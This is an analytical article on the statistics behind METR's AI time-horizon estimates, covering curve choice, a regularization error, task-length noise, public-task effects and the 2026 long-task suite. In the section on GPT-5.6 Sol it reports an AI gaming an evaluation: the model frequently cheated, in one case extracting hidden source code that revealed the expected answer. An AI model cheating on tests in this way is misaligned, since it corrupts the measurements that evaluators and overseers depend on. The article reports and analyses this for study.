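Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which implies a slope parameter of about 0.6. On that curve, the predicted success rate is 37% at 30 hours, where the suite ends, and falls to 20% only at about 120 hours.

### The regularization mistake

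METR meant to use plain maximum likelihood. Until 3 March, its software instead maximised

C × Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)) − β²

with C set to 10. The sum is METR's usual measure of how well the curve fits. The last term is a penalty that grows with the slope parameter β, so the software preferred curves slightly flatter than the ones that fitted best. The software still contains the penalty, but METR has raised C to 100,000, which makes it negligible.

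A flatter curve raises the horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. A strong model solves most of the suite, so most tasks are shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve through its results on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the suite, so most tasks are longer than its horizon, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. The next table shows both effects for three hypothetical models whose success rates on one-hour tasks are known.

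| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 50% horizon, slope 0.8 | 50% horizon, slope 0.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.7 hours | 7.2 hours | +28% |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | none |
| 20% | 10.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes | −22% |

The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's by about 17%. It changed the 50% horizons of earlier models less, but their 80% horizons more.

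In 2025, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of this kind of penalty twentyfold, and their results hardly changed. But the best model in their data had a horizon of under two hours, so it still failed many tasks in the suite. The strength of the penalty mattered more in 2026 because the leading model failed few of the tasks.

### Failures on easy tasks

Even without the penalty, Opus 4.6's horizon depended partly on its results on very short tasks, because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. For most models, failures on long tasks limit how far the flatter curve extends, but Opus 4.6 had too few of them to do this.

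To measure the effect, METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success and fitted the curve again. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Without those failures, the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9, so predicted success fell faster as tasks got longer. The same change made no substantial difference to any other model's 50% horizon.

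Some evidence suggests that the steeper curve is closer to the truth. By the April critique's count, Opus 4.6 solved 94% of tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. The published curve gives 91% at the short end and 81% at the long end, so the model's success rate was above the curve across the whole band. The steeper curve gives 96% and 87%, which fits better. This is only a rough check, because it ignores the lower weights METR gives to tasks from large families.

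Failures on HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes probably influence the models' horizons more than failures on the single-step SWAA tasks do. Leaving out all 66 SWAA tasks changes the horizons by less than 10%.

### Other curves through the same results

METR compared its logistic curve with 11 alternatives, most of them designed to be less sensitive to easy failures. One gave all models the same slope. Another multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task had some chance of failure. A third used a Weibull curve from survival analysis, which treats failing a task as a death. Some minimised squared errors instead of maximising likelihood, so that near-certain predictions had less influence on the fit. Others smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a fixed formula.

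For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models generally varied less. The alternative methods mostly lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raised their 80% horizons. The approximate figures below for four of the curves are calculated from percentages in the same METR note.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, private tasks only |
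|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| Logistic with the 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.0 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 5.8 hours |

The ceiling may have had little effect because it was too high. METR took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Opus 4.6 failed about 2% of the time on tasks under four minutes, so a 0.5% allowance for failure covers only about a quarter of those failures.

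#### Which curve predicts best?

METR tested each model's curve by refitting it without one task family at a time, using the new curve to predict the model's results on the missing tasks, and measuring the error. It left out whole families because results on similar tasks would have made the predictions too easy.

The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both of METR's measures of error. METR's original logistic curve, the Weibull curve and one of the smoothing methods did almost as well. METR concludes that estimating a separate slope for each model adds too much noise to be worthwhile. It had first tried pulling the slopes towards their average, and predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal. The mistaken penalty had pulled the slopes towards zero, which had no such justification.

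This is a good reason to prefer 8.4 hours to 12 as the central estimate for Opus 4.6. The shared slope is about 0.84, well above the 0.6 that the model's own results gave. But the test could check predictions only for tasks of up to 30 hours. If Opus 4.6 is unusually good at long tasks for its success rate on short ones, a shared slope will underestimate its horizon. A shared slope also makes every model's 50% horizon about 5.2 times its 80% horizon, so the trends in the two horizons would no longer be separate evidence.

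The shape of the curve may matter less when a benchmark covers a model's range better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The researchers also fitted an exponential curve, in which success decays with human time rather than its logarithm. Both methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The researchers regard METR's logistic curve as a convenient summary that does not explain why models fail harder problems.

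### Private and public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers may have trained models on them. The public tasks are one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. When METR recalculated the horizons without these tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

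To find the cause, METR looked at the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not solved every time. Almost all of the newer model's gains were on four machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: program-writing contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
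| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: local research question | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. The RE-Bench tasks reward making a program or model perform as well as possible, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of that type. METR therefore treats the scores as legitimate and the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter. The five RE-Bench tasks make up nearly a sixth of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more.

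Leaving out the public tasks also makes the jump from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 look much smaller. On the full suite, GPT-5.2's horizon was about six hours and Opus 4.6's was twice as long. If GPT-5.2's horizon changed by no more than 10% without the public tasks, as it did for most models, Opus 4.6's lead on the private tasks was between about 10% and a third. Either version of the suite would have been a reasonable choice, so a doubling in two months is weak evidence that progress accelerated.

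The next table compares these changes by converting them into months of progress, assuming that horizons double every four months.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the penalty | 14.5 to 12 hours | 1.1 months |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | 12 to 9 hours | 1.7 months |
| Giving all models the same slope | 12 to 8.4 hours | 2.1 months |
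| Using only private tasks | 12 to 7.2 hours | 2.9 months |
| Same slope and only private tasks | 12 to 5.8 hours | 4.2 months |

Every change lowers the estimate, but even the last one leaves it within the published interval. Errors in the task lengths could shift the estimate further, and METR was least sure how to assess this source of uncertainty.

### A chart without the top of the interval

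The April critique also criticized METR's chart for hiding much of this uncertainty, because the vertical axis stopped below the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval. The lower end of the interval is the estimate divided by about 2.4, and the upper end is about 5.5 times the estimate. If horizons double every four months, going from the estimate to the upper end would take about ten months.

The critics argued that the intervals were too wide to separate even models that clearly differed in ability. The intervals for GPT-4 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. Overlap can make two models look harder to separate than they are, because the models share much of their error. A METR employee still agreed that METR needed a better way to present the uncertainty and that its task suite could not accurately measure Opus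 4.6's horizon.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour notice

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". According to The Decoder, METR had tested the model during a limited period in March and arrived at a central estimate of at least 16 hours for its horizon, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR gave no exact figure because it no longer publishes precise estimates above 16 hours.

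The interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, even though only five tasks take 16 hours or more. With a typical slope of 0.86, five independent tasks at a model's horizon would alone determine the horizon only to within a factor of nearly eight in each direction. The published interval runs from about half the estimate to three and a half times it. The extra precision comes from shorter tasks and is justified only if the logistic curve has the right shape.

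METR thought the suite could still identify a model far more capable than the best public ones, but warned against using results in this range for precise comparisons or extrapolations. Alexander Barry also points out in an online comment that METR tested an early checkpoint, saved before training was complete, which seems to have been notably less capable than the model Anthropic launched on 7 April.

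METR's page listed three other recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, as having no published horizon. METR cites its limited capacity for testing, but it also has a policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind. On a saturated suite, that policy could exclude the strongest models most often, which would make a trend line through the remaining models too flat. Kinniment and colleagues did not report results on longer tasks until November.

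#### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) used the same suite to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
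|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The model's horizon is slightly shorter than that of Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier, when calculated under METR's usual rule.

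### Filling the gap with invented tasks

Another group ran out of difficult tasks in September 2026 and tried a different solution. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers questions without a chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that models usually produce first. The paper's horizons are not comparable with METR's because the tasks and conditions differ, but the statistical problem is the same.

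The researchers tested the model on 31 short-answer benchmarks, including mathematics, puzzles and programming questions. It scored at least 98% on ten of them. The fitted curve gave a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours, but the bootstrap median was 7.2 hours, and the 95% interval ran from 13 minutes to far longer than any of the tasks.

They then added ten invented benchmarks of 500 questions each, with task lengths from two to 96 hours, and assumed that the model would score zero on all of them. The estimated horizon fell from 150 minutes to about 19, with an interval of eight minutes to one hour. They chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks that the model had almost completely solved. Other choices gave different results:

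| Invented benchmarks, all scored zero | Median 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

Adding invented benchmarks narrows the intervals without providing any more information about the model. The bootstrap treats the assumed zeros as observations, so its interval leaves out any doubt about whether those zeros are correct.

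A commenter objected that the fitted curve does not predict zeros on long tasks and asked what other evidence supported the zeros. The original curve implies a success rate of just over 50% on two-hour tasks and still 27% on 96-hour tasks. One of the researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when the model solves nearly everything. The model also did poorly on some much shorter puzzles, scoring 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a similar number puzzle, so it would probably fail much longer versions. The researcher conceded that the method was "not super principled".

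Assuming near-total failure seems reasonable for tasks that would take a person days and that the model must answer immediately. The exact horizon is much less certain, because it depends on how many assumed failures the researchers add. They also tried removing the benchmarks on which the model's performance did not vary, which gave 9.2 minutes, but they think this is probably too low. They judge the horizon to be 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which used only mathematics, is consistent with that.

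Adding invented failures to METR's suite would shorten the horizons there too, but METR would find them harder to justify. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks.

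## March to November 2026: how uncertain task lengths affect the trend

METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the task lengths. The bootstrap redraws tasks thousands of times, but a task recorded at 16 hours counts as exactly 16 hours in every redraw, whether ten people completed it or one researcher guessed its length. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR measured these errors and tried to estimate their effect on the horizons.

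### How noisy the lengths are

A task's true length here means the geometric mean of the times that a very large number of successful baseliners would take. METR assumed that each baseliner's time equals the true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated the spread of that factor from tasks that several people had completed. It measured the error in researchers' estimates using tasks that were first estimated and later successfully baselined.

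By this analysis, 80% of single baselines are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. On the natural-log scale, the standard deviations are 0.78 for one baseline and 1.05 for an estimate. With n baselines, the baseline standard deviation falls to 0.78/√n.

The estimates may be less accurate than a standard deviation of 1.05 implies. A standard deviation that size would put 70% of them within a factor of three of the baseliners' times, but Barry recalls hearing that only about 60% were.

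### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimated

A task recorded at 16 hours could be a four-hour task whose length METR overestimated, or a 64-hour task whose length it underestimated. Errors in the two directions are about equally common, but the suite contains many four-hour tasks and probably hardly any 64-hour ones, so the task is more likely to be a four-hour one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of tasks halves with every doubling of true length. If the errors have standard deviation s on the natural-log scale, the typical true length is the recorded length multiplied by e^(−s²). For a task recorded at 16 hours, this gives:

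| Source of the recorded length | s | 80% of errors within a factor of | Typical true length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 5.3 hours |
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 8.7 hours |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 | 13.7 hours |

The bias disappears where longer and shorter tasks are equally common, as they roughly are in the middle of METR's suite. It is largest at the long end, where longer tasks become scarce and METR has the fewest baselines. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the guessed lengths of long tasks as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally.

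Errors in recorded task lengths lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because a model that solves a five-hour task recorded at 16 hours gets credit for 16 hours of work. The same errors tend to shorten 80% horizons. If METR records a ten-hour task at two hours and a model fails it, the model appears to have failed an easy task, which flattens its curve of success rate against task length.

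### Capping the lengths and adding noise

METR's simplest check was to lower every task length above eight hours to eight. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, although no task in the altered data was longer than that. METR therefore doubts that wild overestimates of the longest tasks explain the long horizons. However, the cap does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six.

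The second check used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", a statistical method for noisy measurements. The analyst adds more noise to METR's task lengths, sees how the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to estimate what the horizons would be without noise.

METR multiplied the lengths by random factors, using less noise for tasks with more baselines and none for the SWAA tasks. The amount of added noise is λ, and λ = 1 adds as much variance as METR thinks the lengths already contain. For each value of λ, it made 200 altered datasets and calculated the horizons again. It then fitted the relation

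horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(gλ)

where g says how strongly a model's horizon responds to noise. Setting λ = −1 represents removing the noise that was there from the start, so the corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by e^(−g).

For Opus 4.6 and METR's usual curve, e^g is about 1.57. Doubling the noise variance lengthens the horizon by 57% on average, and removing the noise would shorten it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR repeated the calculation with other curves:

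| Curve | Published lengths | Noise removed | Noise removed, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's method) | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with the 0.995 ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

The correction brings the four estimates much closer together. The shared-slope estimate falls by only 6%, probably because noise lengthens the horizon mainly by flattening Opus 4.6's own curve, and a slope fitted to all the models can't flatten as much to fit one of them. This is another reason to prefer the shared slope.

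METR puts the likely reduction for its usual curve at 25–40%, but with very little confidence. The method extrapolates to a noise level for which there are no data. Even in the simulations, adding the existing amount of noise a second time raised Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR can't rule out a true reduction of zero or of 60%. For 80% horizons, it suggests an increase of about 20%, again with a wide range.

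Noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction lowers only the newest end of the trend line and makes it less steep. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 57 minutes on the enlarged suite, and Opus 4.6 came out about eleven and a half months later. Between the two, the horizon doubled every 3.1 months using the published figure for Opus 4.6 and every 3.8 months using the corrected one. A line fitted to many models would change less than this two-model comparison.

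### Failed baselines and the opposite bias

METR calculates task lengths from successful baselines only, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If half the baseliners run out of time, the average includes only the faster half. Statisticians call the other attempts censored, because they show only that a person who stopped after eight hours without a solution would have needed longer.

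To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that people's completion times vary as much as METR found, with a standard deviation of 0.78, and that everyone who has not finished within eight hours fails.

| Median time if everyone could finish | Share who finish within eight hours | Length recorded from successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
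| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

Between the second row and the last, the true length quadruples while the recorded length rises by only two-thirds. A model that progressed from four-hour to 16-hour tasks would appear to have gained less than one doubling instead of two.

The real bias is probably smaller. As Kwa and colleagues argue, many baseliners failed for reasons other than slowness, so counting all of them as slow workers would make the tasks look too long. The bias also doesn't affect tasks that nobody completed, because METR estimates their lengths. In its March note, METR lists failed baselines among the complications it had not yet tried to model.

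*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the failures to measure how reliable people are. It fits a logistic curve to the baseliners' success rates and finds the task length at which a model's curve crosses the human one. Below that length, the model is more reliable than the baseliners. This crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

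The large gap between the two rates is mostly a matter of geometry. If a model's slope parameter is β and the human one is β_H, and both stay constant, then each doubling of the model's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by

2^(β/(β − β_H))

When the two curves are almost equally steep, a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. If the human curve were 72% as steep as the models', a doubling time of 6.8 months would become 1.9 months with the same underlying progress. The result also depends on how often the baseliners failed long tasks, a rate METR considers artificially high.

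### Which errors change the doubling time

The errors described so far pull in opposite directions, and they matter for the trend only if they grow or shrink with task length. Suppose a task's true length t is related to its recorded length r by a power law:

t = c × r^k

A horizon is itself a task length, so it converts in the same way:

log h_true = log c + k × log h_recorded

METR's trend line is log h_recorded = a + b × (release date). Substituting this gives

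log h_true = (log c + ka) + kb × (release date)

The constant c moves the whole line up or down and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The exponent k multiplies the slope, so

true doubling time = recorded doubling time / k

A doubling time of four months becomes five months if the exponent k is 0.8, and 3.3 months if it is 1.2. Overestimating the lengths of the longest tasks corresponds to k below 1, while leaving out failed baselines corresponds to k above 1.

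An exponent of 0.8 implies a large error over a wide range of task lengths. If METR had recorded one-minute tasks correctly, its 30-hour tasks would really take 6.7 hours. Over a shorter range, a smaller error would be enough to make the true doubling time a quarter longer than the recorded one. The next table shows how much METR would have to overstate Opus 4.6's horizon, relative to the earlier model's, to produce that difference.

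| Trend from | To Opus 4.6, recorded rise | Relative overstatement needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 (about 2 seconds) | 21,600-fold | 7.4 times |
| GPT-4, 2023 (about 3.5 minutes) | 206-fold | 2.9 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 (57 minutes) | 12.6-fold | 1.7 times |

Uncertain task lengths are a minor problem for the long-run trend but a serious one for the trend of the past year. A 7.4-fold error between seconds-long and day-long tasks is hard to believe, but a 1.7-fold error between one-hour and 12-hour tasks is quite possible, since the SIMEX correction for Opus 4.6 is almost that large.

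### The reanalysis of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans when estimating the time horizons and the doubling time. It accounted for the small number of baselines per task, failed attempts, and tasks whose length METR had only estimated.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a four-month doubling time would stay between roughly 3.6 and 4.4 months. For changes that small, the exponent in the power law would have to be between about 0.9 and 1.1.

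The intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. If that figure refers to the logarithmic scale, an interval of a factor of two in each direction becomes a factor of 2.2. The change is modest, even though individual task lengths are noisy, because independent errors partly cancel when a horizon depends on many tasks. The choice of tasks remains a much larger source of uncertainty. If the two sources are independent, errors in task length account for less than a quarter of the combined variance.

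Errors in task length do not cancel if they all go in the same direction. When ErnestScribbler shifted all the lengths together by the typical difference between people, horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The full range is a factor of 5.3, or 2.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is nearly ten months of growth. But such a shift acts like the constant c in the power law, so it barely affects the doubling time.

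Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, or between a third and just over half of a doubling. Even if the lower figure applied to the oldest models and the higher one to the newest, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling to the whole trend. The increase is similar in size to the reduction METR found for Opus 4.6 with SIMEX, but the two don't cancel, because METR's correction applies mainly to the newest models and so changes the slope more.

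Stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, METR recorded hard tasks as shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones. Suppose the baseliners on eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those on four-minute tasks. The recorded lengths differ by a factor of 120, but for people of equal skill they would differ by a factor of 240. The exponent k is then log 240 / log 120, or 1.14, and a four-month doubling time becomes 3.5 months. Testing for this bias would require records of who made each attempt, so that an analyst could compare the same people across tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

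### Does every doubling represent the same progress?

Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, a tenfold increase from three to 30 minutes might not raise the difficulty for AI by the same amount as one from 30 minutes to five hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian examined this question with item response theory, using 228 tasks and 26 models.

In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, the theory gives each task a difficulty θ and each AI model an ability α. The chance of success is

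p = σ(α − βθ)

with one slope β for all models. The analyst estimates the difficulties and abilities together from the table of passes and failures. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, however long it takes a person.

Nguyen and Fithian then relate task difficulty to human time with a curve that can bend but never falls as time increases. METR's method in effect assumes that this curve is a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian also let each task and task family deviate randomly from the curve, since tasks of equal length are not equally hard.

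The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For illustration, suppose each doubling of task length adds a quarter of a unit of difficulty in the flat stretch and one unit elsewhere, and that the best models gain one unit of ability every four months. Both steps in the next table are tenfold increases in task length, or 3.3 doublings.

| Step in time horizon | Added difficulty | Time needed |
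|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.8 units | 3.3 months |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 units | 13.3 months |

Someone who watched only the horizons would see very fast progress followed by a sharp slowdown, although ability rose steadily throughout.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was more than a fit to noise by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results on each group from the other four. Their two models scored better on average than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones the methods gave nearly the same curves.

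Nguyen and Fithian did not estimate a new doubling time, and their results do not contradict exponential growth. When they plotted the models' abilities instead of their horizons, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's (R² = 0.996). METR's published horizons were closer to these rescaled abilities than to the horizons from the flexible curve. They suggest that METR may inadvertently be measuring ability, with the conversion into minutes less accurate in the flat stretch. The difference matters mainly for trends that start in 2023 or 2024, inside the flat stretch.

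The paper treats METR's task lengths as correct, so it can't show how much of the mismatch between length and difficulty comes from errors in the lengths. Barry similarly argues, in an online comment on another item-response model, that a single parameter for how far difficulty departs from task length also absorbs the noise in METR's length estimates.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI can support claims that AI is improving exponentially or that one model was a big leap. Such claims require a scale on which each step represents the same gain in capability, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that models now complete longer tasks, because hours of human work are a meaningful unit even if some doublings are harder than others.

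But a forecast also assumes that future doublings will take as long as past ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours, where the suite they studied ends. A month-long task is about two and a half doublings longer than that, which would take ten months at four months per doubling. If each of those doublings added twice as much difficulty as the earlier ones, they would take 20 months at the same steady rate of improvement in ability.

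## November 2026: longer tasks and a doubling time of 3.6 months

On 20 November 2026, METR published its first trend to include tasks longer than 30 hours. Kinniment and colleagues combined the TH1.1 suite with a new set of tasks, TH2, the longest of which would take a skilled person about 200 hours. Across both sets, the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, with a confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

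The new doubling time of 3.6 months is not a sign of a further speed-up. It falls between two earlier METR estimates based on TH1.1 alone, 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, which differ only in their starting year. Both are inside the new interval, while the long-run doubling time of about six and a half months is outside it.

### Strong models, no usable horizon

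By the time TH2 appeared, METR had spent half a year assessing models that its old tasks could not measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, a method that works only if the model fails most of the tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not set an upper limit, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

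METR still described the results as consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this view. But the results set no upper limit on the model's time horizon, so they are also consistent with a model well above the trend.

In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with verifiable results. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic reported in a questionnaire and an interview. The task shares its name with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A single task can show that one model is better than another, but not how many hours of human work separate them. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

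### How much room the new tasks add

Raising the suite's maximum from 30 hours to 200 adds 2.7 doublings, or about ten months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. METR's old suite became unreliable above 16 hours, roughly half its maximum, and Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April 2026, had already reached that point. If the new suite also becomes unreliable at about half its maximum, the best models will reach that point around February 2027. Using the ends of the interval for the doubling time instead of 3.6 months gives a range from September 2026 to May 2027.

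In March, Cotra had thought her colleagues at METR might struggle to create new software tasks, similar to the old ones, that could measure AI agents through the end of the year. The old data contained 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It never solved the other five, which were too few to show where its success rate falls towards zero.

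### Lengths that nobody has timed

The new tasks are so long that METR could hardly afford to pay people to do them. According to one of the report's authors, only three had formal baselines, and METR offered experts $200 to $350 an hour. At those rates, one person's attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $40,000 to $70,000, and the usual four attempts would cost $160,000 to $280,000.

The three tasks were also relatively easy to verify, so they may be a poor guide to how well METR estimates the length of the others. A task with a clear end point is probably easier to estimate than one where much of the work is deciding what to build.

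When METR had no reliable baseline for a task in the older suite, it based the task's length on an expert's estimate or on the completion time from a quality-assurance test. Neither is a close substitute for timing several people who are new to the task.

METR's earlier analysis found that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. For a task estimated at 200 hours, that gives a range of 50 to 800 hours. This range may be too narrow, because the analysis used tasks that people later completed, all much shorter than 200 hours.

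Independent errors in the estimated task lengths would partly cancel. If 20 such tasks determined a model's horizon, and each estimate had the error METR found, their average length would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true value in 95% of cases. An error common to all the estimates would remain, and it would affect only the newest models, whose horizons depend on the new tasks.

The next table shows how such an error would change the doubling time. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 57 minutes in February 2025. Extending the 3.6-month trend 20 months from there gives a hypothetical model with a recorded horizon of 45 hours.

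| True length of the new tasks | True horizon after 20 months | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the recorded length | 89 hours | 3.1 months |
| As recorded | 45 hours | 3.6 months |
| Half the recorded length | 22 hours | 4.4 months |
| A quarter of the recorded length | 11 hours | 5.6 months |

METR would have to have overestimated the lengths of the new tasks by a factor of about 2.8 for the true doubling time to be 4.9 months, the upper end of the interval. That would be a large error for a whole group of tasks, though not for a single estimate. It is hard to guess which direction any error would go. People often underestimate how long big projects take, which would make the recorded lengths too short. But a task is also more likely to be recorded as one of the longest if someone overestimated its length.

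ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in how long tasks take humans barely changes the doubling time. This may not hold when the latest points in the trend depend on tasks that hardly anyone has completed.

### An interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months

The two ends of the interval describe very different rates of progress:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon 20 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
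|---|---|---|
| 4.9 months | 5.5-fold | 16 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 45 hours |
| 2.1 months | 52-fold | 700 hours |

At the slow end, the best models of autumn 2026 would be about where METR placed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. At the fast end, they would already be far beyond month-long tasks. (The real uncertainty about any one model is not quite this large, because METR also has that model's own results.)

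TH1.1's interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days, so its upper end was 1.5 times its lower end. The new interval's upper end is 2.3 times its lower end, making it about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but its estimate of the trend through those models is less precise than its estimate of the older trend.

The interval is also lopsided, with a lower end 42% below the estimate and an upper end 36% above it. The imbalance is larger when measured in slope, which is the inverse of doubling time. The estimate of 3.6 months is a slope of 0.28 doublings a month, and the lower end of 2.1 months is a slope of 0.48. An interval symmetric in slope would extend down to 0.08 doublings a month, a doubling time of more than a year, but the actual upper end is under five months.

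So the data constrain how slow the trend could be much better than how fast it could be. A shortage of very hard tasks would produce this pattern, as it did in Claude Opus 4.5's interval on the first suite.

The interval is therefore fairly good evidence against a return to a seven-month doubling time, provided the new tasks are comparable with the old ones and the lengths assigned to them are roughly right. It is weak evidence against a doubling time of two and a half or three months.

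### Joining two sets of tasks

Fitting one trend across TH1.1 and TH2 assumes that a doubling of task length reflects the same increase in difficulty for AI in both. If the new tasks are systematically easier for AI than old tasks of the same length would be, the newest models will appear to have improved faster than they have.

Cotra describes a difference of this kind. By March, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Cotra attributes this to the projects being extremely well specified, more so than the tasks in METR's suite. She thought agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on such work, while METR's best estimate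 for any model was 12 hours.

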